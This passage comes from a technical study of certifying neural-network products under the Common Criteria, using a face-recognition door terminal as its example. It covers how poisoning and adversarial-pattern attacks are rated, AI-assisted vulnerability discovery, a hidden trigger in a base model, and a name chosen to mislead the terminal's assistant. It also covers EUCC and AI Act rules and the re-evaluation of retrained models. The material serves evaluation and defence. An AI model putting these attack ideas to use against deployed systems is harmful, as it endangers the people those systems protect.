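A more basic difficulty with rating such attacks is combining different kinds of effort on one scale. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models, includes a case study of a poisoning attack on a network that recognises road signs. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. The framework has no common scale for these figures and reports them separately. CCMB's table avoids this problem by assigning points, but the person who assigns them has to decide, for example, that an expert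 counts for one point less than two months of work. Evaluators of smart cards have adapted the table to their own technology, but no comparable table exists yet for models.

### ISO/IEC 25959

A standard under development, ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", is meant to provide one. The British Standards Institution published the project proposal for comment as ISO/IEC NP 25959. The original scope is image recognition, for uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, though the proposal allows for use in other fields.

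The main argument for the project is the number of papers an evaluator would have to search. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title and 613 had "poisoning attacks", compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common flaw in ordinary software. At 20 minutes per paper, one evaluator would need about 23 working weeks to read the 2,750 papers on adversarial attacks. With a suitable table, the evaluator could ignore papers whose attacks require more effort than the stated attacker can make.

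The existing table is too general for this, according to the proposal. The new one would describe the five factors in terms that researchers already use:

- whether the attacker knows the network's internals (a white-box attack) or can only observe its answers (a black-box attack)
- how many hours of graphics processor time the attack takes
- how many times the attacker has to query the network
- how noticeable the change to the image is

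It would also explain how the four levels of attack potential relate to regulations with only three levels of assurance. The proposal describes three corresponding levels of risk:

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks the evaluator should concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | personal use without security implications | black-box attacks by someone who knows little about deep learning |
| Significant | an automated checkout that recognises products | physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world |
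| High | object recognition in a self-driving car | white-box attacks by someone who knows the training data, the architecture and the defences |

At the high level, the evaluator should look for attacks that can break the same or similar defences, which would cover adaptive attackers. Because the attacker is assumed to have full knowledge, a developer could not rely on keeping the weights secret.

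The low level is more doubtful. Evaluators at that level would leave out attacks that use training to produce the deceptive pattern. This would probably exclude the pattern from a public substitute, so an evaluator might never try it on the terminal. Under the existing table, the same attack gets 6 points and the terminal fails at every level. The editors can resolve this conflict by giving such attacks more points, but they would need to justify at least four more, because a total of 9 is still Basic.

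The project grew out of a preliminary study of AI evaluation that began in April 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2025). Eight national standards bodies supported it. DIN, the German standards body, gives the start date as 18 September 2025 and lists the document as a working draft on its project page, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. By mid-2026, ISO listed it at stage 20.60, where the working group circulates comments during preparation. It still has to go through a committee draft, an enquiry among national bodies and final approval, so evaluators cannot expect a finished table soon.

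Seira Hidano described the current work in an ICCC talk in October 2026. Eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are developing realistic attack scenarios, and they now also consider large language models and AI agents. A trial in which evaluators apply the points to an example product is only a possible future project. Without such a trial, nobody will know whether two laboratories using the table would reach the same total.

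Attacks on language models may require different rating factors. A deceptive image often has to look harmless to people nearby, but an attacker who types text in private doesn't have this constraint. A visitor might try a few names in an afternoon and find one to register under that misleads the terminal's assistant. With public knowledge, standard equipment and easy access, the attack would get 1 point. If the attack worked, the assistant would fail at every level unless ordinary code prevented the harm.

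### AI-assisted attackers

The rating gives points for time and expertise on the assumption that people do the work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported a case where an AI system did most of it. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Claude took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The people involved mainly managed the project and checked computations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise.

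An evaluator would not rate this attack under AVA_VAN, because CCMB excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis. But the table's points can show how much such help changes the rating. If a human expert would have needed more than six months, the attack would have scored 19 points for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 25 would have made it Beyond High. At 60 hours, the time scores 1 point, and a project manager with some technical background might count as proficient, which scores 3.

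The equipment is harder to rate, since the table has no factor for money. CCMB counts hundreds of networked computers as specialised equipment, at 4 points. Equipment that is very expensive or has controlled distribution counts as bespoke, at 7 points. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* notes that Anthropic had chosen not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly, so the model was bespoke by that definition. The total would then be 11, or Enhanced-Basic. If a similar model became generally available and cheaper, it might count as specialised, which would lower the total to 8, or Basic.

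The same question affects the automated attack on the door terminal. The attack is rated at 11 points, including 4 for specialised equipment. If the evaluator classified the AI system as bespoke equipment, the total would be 14, and the terminal would pass at EAL4 instead of failing. Two laboratories that agree on every technical detail of an attack could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they classify an AI subscription differently.

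The attack on HAWK is good evidence that AI can replace months of expert work on a mathematical problem when a computer can check the solution. Attacks on the door terminal are partly similar, because a program can measure how close each pattern comes to the similarity limit. But someone still has to print the pattern and wear it in front of a real camera, under light that the program may have modelled badly, so cutting the time to less than a day may be optimistic. If the automated attack took 60 hours, like the one on HAWK, the total would rise only from 11 to 12, and the terminal would still fail at EAL4.

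Attackers can also target the ordinary code around the neural network. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own. An intruder with a similar tool might not bother with patterned glasses if the tool found a flaw in the terminal's image decoder.

### Responses from evaluators

At the ICCC in autumn 2026, officials of the Italian cybersecurity agency ACN described two problems for certification. Developers increasingly use AI to build products that human evaluators struggle to understand with the resources of a normal evaluation. Patches also protect customers less than before. According to ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), attackers use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program within minutes and find vulnerabilities from the difference. An attacker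 could similarly run the old and new versions of a retrained face network on many images and study the decisions that differ.

In ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), ACN's Mirko Malacario argues that certification should evolve and that AI will change the roles of the people involved without replacing them. Malacario and Naruki Kai, an editor of ISO/IEC 25959, were on a panel whose agenda included calculating attack potential, but the panel's description, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, proposes no new values for that calculation.

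Certification bodies could change the values without waiting for a new standard, because an existing rule lets them prescribe another method. They could tell laboratories to assume that every attacker has a current AI system. Expertise would then rarely score more than 3 points, and long development times would need a specific justification. The drawback is that many products would fail at levels they now reach, including some whose weaknesses an AI system could not exploit.

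Laboratories could instead use AI systems to attack the product and record how long an attack takes and what it costs. CERT-EU has built an AI-based pipeline for penetration testing and recommends that defenders adopt such tools responsibly. For the door terminal, an evaluator could give an AI system the weights, a fixed budget and one week. If the system found a working pattern, the evaluator could base the rating on a measurement instead of an estimate. Even if it found none, a newer system might succeed a few months later, so the evaluator should report the system's version and the budget.

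Repeating such a test may be difficult, because an AI system can act differently each time and its supplier may withdraw the version the laboratory used. In ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), Marc Le Guin of the German laboratory TÜVIT presents examples from evaluation work and stresses the Common Criteria's high demands for reproducibility. The description of the ICCC panel also mentions concerns about data protection and about evaluators losing their skills. A developer who has given a laboratory a model's weights in confidence may well object if the evaluator uploads them to another company's AI service.

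## Scheme rules, recognition and retraining after certification

A laboratory can measure error rates, repeat a training run or use an AI system to attack a network, but the results count towards a certificate only if the certification body accepts them. To settle this before an evaluation starts, a certification body can issue an interpretation for its own laboratories, a technical community can write evaluation activities into a protection profile, or ISO can amend the standard.

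### Interpretations by a certification body

A scheme can issue an interpretation quickly because no other country has to agree to it. For example, ANSSI found that the methodology lacked detail on source code analysis and wrote a note to add it for evaluations at AVA_VAN.3 or higher. The note covers only programming languages such as C, Java and Python, so it gives laboratories no instructions for a weights file. ANSSI could write a similar note on which files it accepts as the implementation representation of a network and what an evaluator should do with them.

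An interpretation applies only in the scheme that issues it, unless another scheme adopts it. ANSSI's *Evaluations de générateurs d'aléa selon AIS20/31 dans le schéma français* adopts the German rules for random number generators, including the evidence the developer must supply, for use in the French scheme. It requires at least EAL4 with more thorough tests of the design. German rules for face networks could apply in French evaluations in the same way, but only if ANSSI adopted them.

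### Evaluation activities in a protection profile

A technical community can replace the methodology's general work units with specific instructions for one type of product. Part 4 of the Common Criteria sets out how to write these instructions, which it calls evaluation activities. ISO (2026) published its second edition in May, and according to the final draft, the main changes are corrections of typographical and editorial errors. An activity for the false acceptance rate of the door terminal could contain the following:

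- Objective: determine whether the terminal meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 in FIA_FID_EXT.1.1.
- Input from the developer: the weights, a way to feed in images, and a list of the people in the training data.
- Tools: images of 77,500 people whom the developer has not seen, and several lists of 200 employees.
- Evaluator competence: experience with biometric tests and statistics.
- Strategy: compare each stranger with one list, under the light and at the distances given in the ST.
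- Pass or fail: pass with at most three false acceptances.
- Report: the version of the weights and the errors under each condition.
- Rationale: why this activity does the job of the work units from which it derives.

The rationale is easy to write for the evaluator's own tests under ATE_IND, because the activity is such a test. It is much harder to write for ADV_TDS.3-16, because the community would have to argue that a measured error rate can replace the evaluator's understanding of the mechanism. BIO-iTC did not need to make this argument for phones because it chose sufficiently low assurance requirements.

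If a protection profile prescribes evaluation activities, laboratories must follow them, but ISO notes that an evaluation authority can decline to approve particular activities and refuse evaluations that require them. A community writing a profile therefore needs the support of the certification bodies in the countries where its members want to sell.

### ISO/IEC 26160

An amendment by ISO would have the widest effect and take the longest. The project for AI functions, ISO/IEC 26160, is still at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP 26160*, the project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). Work began on 3 February 2026, and in June ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, which marks its registration in the committee's work programme. The longest of ISO's standard timetables is three years, so publication could come as late as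 2029.

The document is to provide AI-specific application notes for assurance requirements and work units. A note can explain how to apply a work unit to a network, for instance by stating that the training data belong on the configuration list. It may not help if a network cannot satisfy the work unit's wording, because an application note normally explains a requirement without replacing it.

The scope also mentions an extended class of functional requirements for AI, but in weaker terms, since the document only "considers" them. If the class appears, the terminal maker could take an error-rate requirement from it instead of inventing FIA_FID_EXT.1, and two products with the same claim would be easier to compare.

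### Positions of the national schemes

Interest in evaluating AI products has grown quickly, judging by the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC). ICCC (2025) had one session on AI with three talks, including one from Malaysia on a government platform for testing AI. The programme for the 2026 conference in Rome listed four talks and a panel on evaluating AI products on the last day alone.

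The French scheme is the furthest along of those on that programme. Julie Chuzel of ANSSI and Renaud Squelard of Serma Safety & Security, whose business includes security evaluation, presented the French proposal. The French laboratories that would have to apply the methods helped write them as members of ANSSI's working group. According to ICCC, the group is still seeking international approval, but ANSSI could already use the methods in France by issuing a note.

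Officials of the Italian agency ACN have so far raised questions but have not proposed a method. Mirko Malacario asks, in the description of his ICCC talk, whether it still makes sense to certify products the same way as before. His ACN colleagues Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi set out to identify risks for certification, according to ICCC.

Neither NIAP, which runs the American scheme, nor BSI gave a talk in Rome with AI in its title. NIAP gave a general update, and BSI staff spoke about topics such as certification strategy, patches and random number generators. Their existing rules are the best guide to how they would treat a model. NIAP would need a profile, or an addition to one, that states what a learned function must do and how a laboratory tests it. BSI already accepts error rates in its biometric profile, and it could add a document on models to its series of interpretations,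 as it did for random number generators. BSI has also worked on documentation for AI components, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) credits it and ACN with negotiating the G7's minimum elements.

### Recognition between countries

More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), according to Patel. Since 2014, members have had to recognise one another's certificates only for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile or at EAL1 or EAL2. An international technical community writes each collaborative profile with the members' endorsement. Developers may add requirements for repairing flaws to an EAL1 or EAL2 evaluation. If a product is certified at a higher level without a collaborative profile, other members recognise only the part of the evaluation up to EAL2.

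Suppose the terminal maker obtains a French certificate at EAL4, and ANSSI has accepted the weights and a set of behavioural tests as implementation evidence. Japan would recognise the certificate only up to EAL2, which doesn't include ADV_IMP, so it would not recognise the part of the evaluation that needed the new method. An American agency that buys for national security systems needs a product certified against a NIAP profile, so the French certificate would be of little use to it at any level.

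Recognition goes further within the EU. Under the European scheme, EUCC, a certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. The scheme has two levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis:

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | Corresponding assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| High | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 | EAL4 to EAL7 |

A terminal that an attacker can defeat with 11 points of attack potential could be certified only at the "substantial" level. One that fails against the 6-point pattern made with a public substitute model could not be certified at either level.

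Within "high", the European Commission permits evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 mainly for smart cards and similar devices, for hardware with a protective case such as payment terminals, and for products covered by a few listed profiles. Laboratories in these fields must follow documents that the Commission has listed as state of the art, including tables for rating attacks, but none of these documents is about neural networks. For any other product, the certification body must justify an exception and propose a method, which the national authority can approve or amend.

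The list could also help terminal makers. If the national authorities endorsed a document on rating attacks against models and the Commission added it to the list, laboratories throughout the EU would have to apply it where relevant. Such a document would take less time than a change to the ISO standard and would apply in more countries than a French or German interpretation.

CCRA membership does not entitle countries outside the EU to issue EUCC certificates. They need a separate agreement with the EU, with stricter conditions for the "high" assurance level. A panel on mutual recognition closed the 2025 conference, and another, titled "Is It Getting Any Better?", closed the 2026 conference.

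### The EU AI Act

Cybersecurity is one of the AI Act's mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems, as Jugel explains for the EU's AI Office in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. It lists five AI-specific problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

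Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act and the EU has published the scheme's reference in its Official Journal. EUCC is one such scheme. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the certificate covers, so a certificate for a terminal whose ST leaves the face network out of the TOE would establish very little under Article 15.

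An ST written with Article 15 in mind could cover more. The evaluator can look for deceptive inputs and confidentiality attacks under AVA_VAN. Poisoning would fall under life-cycle support if the ST added the training data and base model to the configuration list. Model flaws would be the hardest to cover, because the developer would first have to define them, for example as an error rate above a limit.

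The other way to obtain the presumption is to follow a harmonised standard, one that the Commission requested and whose reference it has published. For cybersecurity, that standard is meant to be prEN 18282. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers only AI-specific threats and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. It describes how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. It also covers adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and when to test during the life cycle. The public comment period in Germany ended on 15 July (DIN, 2026), and the comments may still change the text.

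The draft standard is more flexible than the Common Criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider of an AI system may use another and justify it in the technical documentation, whereas a developer who cannot satisfy one Common Criteria work unit fails the evaluation. EUCC also prohibits self-assessment and requires an independent laboratory, but the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own products. A provider who has the choice may therefore find it cheaper to follow the standard than to obtain a certificate. The draft and the Common Criteria can also be used together. For example, the CLR Labs profile takes its list of assets from the draft.

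The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to give providers more time, and cites the delayed standards as one reason. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

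The door terminal is probably not a high-risk system. The Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people, but its recitals exclude systems that only confirm identity for access to premises. If the maker sold the same network for crowd surveillance, Article 15 would apply. The terminal still has to meet the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets general cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements.

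The legal basis of EUCC may also change. The EU is considering replacing the Cybersecurity Act, and the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* lists the replacement as a 2026 proposal. If the Act is replaced, the references in Article 42 would need to point to the new law.

### Minor and major changes

Suppose the terminal has been on sale for a year and wrongly rejects too many people over 70. The maker adds photographs of older volunteers to the training data and retrains the network. The architecture and code stay the same, but all 25 million weights change.

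The certificate does not cover retrained weights, because its holder may sell only products identical to the certified one. To keep the certificate, the maker submits an impact analysis report, which describes the change, the evidence it affects and its effect on assurance. The certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change leads to a maintenance report and needs no new certificate, while a major one leads to a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse the results that still apply.

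Since December 2025, the EUCC scheme has had legal definitions of major and minor changes. The European Commission defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate" and a minor change as one that does not. The Commission's examples of minor changes include editorial corrections and changes that leave the assurance evidence unaffected. A bug fix can be major because its effects are unpredictable.

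Retraining fits the definition of a major change well. Nobody can tell from the new weights whether the terminal admits more strangers than before, and the measured error rates are part of the evidence. Even if the maker argued that the network has the same design and that its own tests show no increase, the laboratory would have to repeat the error-rate tests to confirm this for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Those tests are a large part of a re-evaluation, and calling the change minor should not remove the need for them, though it would save some paperwork.

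A series of small changes can also add up to a major one, as the Commission points out. Suppose a certification body accepts each new network if its false acceptance rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's. A terminal's rate could then rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000 after 17 updates, since $1.1^{17} \approx 5.05$. The certification body should therefore compare every new network with the limit in the ST and with the network that the laboratory first evaluated.

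National authorities must examine at least 4% of certificates each year, which gives the scheme a way to catch makers who ship new weights without telling anyone. Authorities choose certificates by risk, but if they chose at random, each would have an 18% chance of selection over five years. To detect new weights, an inspector would only need to buy a terminal and compare the hash of its weights file with the certified hash.

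### Stored faces and the similarity limit

The new network may not recognise any of the enrolled employees. For each of them, the terminal stores a list of 512 numbers produced by the old network. Training does not fix what each number represents, so the new network may put the same information in different positions in the list.

Suppose, for example, that the old network represented Dana's face as the list (1, 0), and that the terminal measures similarity by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results. Two images of Dana processed by the old network have a similarity of $1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 = 1$. The new network gives (0, 1) for every image of Dana. Two new images still have a similarity of 1, but a new image compared with the stored list (1, 0) has a similarity of $1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 = 0$, so the terminal rejects Dana.

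The maker can ask every employee to enrol again, and the manual would have to explain this. Alternatively, the terminal could keep the enrolment photographs and compute new lists from them after each update. This is more convenient but gives an attacker photographs to steal, so the ST would have to include requirements for protecting them. The maker could also train the new network to produce lists compatible with the old ones, though this might reduce accuracy. The laboratory would then have to test new images against old lists as well.

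The maker also has to set the similarity limit again after retraining. A limit of 0.60 may admit 1 stranger in 50,000 with the old network and 1 in 5,000 with the new one. An evaluator who saw that the code and limit were unchanged might wrongly conclude that this part of the evaluation still applied.

### What the laboratory has to repeat

The laboratory can reuse most results about ordinary code but few about the network's behaviour:

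| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Source code and tests of the PIN function | reuse, after confirming that the code is the same |
| Architecture, inference code and protection of the weights file | reuse |
| Identity of the weights | check the new version number, hash and signature |
| Training records | examine the new images, their sources and their labels; earlier site audits may still apply |
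| False acceptances and false rejections | measure again under every condition in the ST |
| Photographs and masks | repeat every test, including those the old network passed |
| Attacks on the network | repeat the known attacks and search for new ones |
| Manuals | check the instructions for enrolling employees again |

Testing only people over 70 would not be enough. The new images of older people affected all the weights, so the network may now confuse two younger people whom it used to tell apart. The laboratory also cannot assume that a pattern that failed against the old network will fail against the new one.

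Much of the repeated work is quick if the laboratory keeps its test images. The laboratory can run the network on tens of thousands of stored faces within hours and use the same images for differential tests of the old and new networks. Tests with masks and printed patterns take longer because people have to stand in front of a camera.

Frequent retraining would still cause difficulties. If the maker releases new weights every month and the laboratory uses the test with 77,500 strangers, the laboratory needs about 930,000 new people a year to avoid using anyone twice. A terminal with a true rate of 1 in 50,000, which passes one test about 93% of the time, would have an almost 60% chance of failing at least one of the year's 12 tests. The laboratory could reuse its images for several releases if it tells the maker only whether the network passed, but the certification body should decide in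 advance when the laboratory needs to collect new images.

### Patch management

Security updates often cannot wait for a re-evaluation. ISO/IEC TS 9569, a 2023 extension to the Common Criteria, contains assurance requirements for how a developer creates and distributes patches. The laboratory examines the original product and the developer's process, but these requirements do not include tests of the patched product. Each scheme decides how much weight to give the evaluated process. BSI and the German laboratory secuvera gave a talk in Rome on their practical experience with the method.

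For ordinary code, a good process is useful evidence about the next patch because a programmer changes a few lines, a colleague reviews them, and tests show whether the rest still works. For a network, the process can ensure that the maker uses approved images and signs the right file, but networks produced by the same careful process may not all meet the limit. The process would have to include a test of the finished network against a fixed threshold.

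EUCC has its own rules for patches. If the laboratory has evaluated the patch procedure together with the product, the maker can install a patch in three cases and has to inform the certification body or the laboratory within five working days:

- The patch affects only functions outside the TOE. The certificate stays unchanged. This would apply to new weights if the maker had left the face network out of the TOE.
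- The patch is a minor change that the maker defined in advance. The laboratory reviews it afterwards.
- The patch repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects. The maker can distribute it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

A maker might try to define retraining in advance as a minor change, under a procedure that could fix the architecture, the training code, the permitted sources of images and the maximum error rates. A certification body could reasonably insist that the laboratory run its secret test before the maker distributes the new weights, because otherwise the terminals would already be using them when the review began.

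If somebody published a pattern that opens the door, the rule for critical vulnerabilities would let the maker send retrained weights to the terminals at once. But retraining may not stop the next pattern, and EUCC requires the certification body to withdraw the certificate if an attacker of the stated strength can exploit a vulnerability that the maker cannot remedy.

The certificate holder also has to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, including those in known dependencies. For the terminal, this would include attacks on the base model. If researchers discovered a hidden trigger in the base model, the maker would have to analyse its effect on the terminal, even if nobody had yet used the trigger on an installed terminal.

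### Models that keep learning

Some products keep training their models while customers use them. If 1,000 door terminals adjusted their weights after every visitor, each would soon run a different network, and none would match the certified one. Patel lists products with AI components as an open problem for an evaluation approach based on one fixed configuration.

Article 43 of the AI Act allows for systems that keep learning after they are assessed. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. EUCC's category of minor changes defined in advance is the closest equivalent, but it was written for patches that a maker creates and releases, and a terminal that changes its own weights produces no patch for the laboratory to review.

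The simplest solution is to switch learning off in the certified configuration. The terminals could still send images to the maker, with the employees' permission, and the maker could train a new network for all the terminals. The laboratory would then have one weights file to test.

A more limited form of learning changes only the stored faces. To keep up with beards and ageing, the terminal could replace an employee's list after each successful match with a mixture of 90% of the old list and 10% of the new one. An intruder whom the terminal wrongly accepts as the employee could exploit this, because each wrong match would make the next one easier. After seven in a row, the employee's original list would contribute only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the stored one.

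The maker can limit this drift with ordinary code. The terminal keeps the original list and opens the door only if two conditions hold:

```
if (similarity(face, current_list) >= 0.60
        and similarity(face, original_list) >= 0.50):
    open_door()
```

The terminal can never admit anyone whose similarity to an original list is below 0.50, whatever it has learned. The laboratory can therefore measure how many strangers reach 0.50 against the original lists and use that figure as an upper limit on false acceptances. The figure will be higher than the one for 0.60, so the maker may have to claim a higher error rate, but it holds for every list the terminal could learn.

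No comparable limit exists if the terminal changes the weights themselves. The maker could store test images in each terminal and install new weights only if they pass. An evaluator could read the code for this check and confirm that an attacker cannot skip it. But with 3,000 images of different strangers, even an error-free test supports an error-rate limit of only about 1 in 1,000. The terminal would also use the same images for every update, and would sooner or later install a network that had passed by chance.
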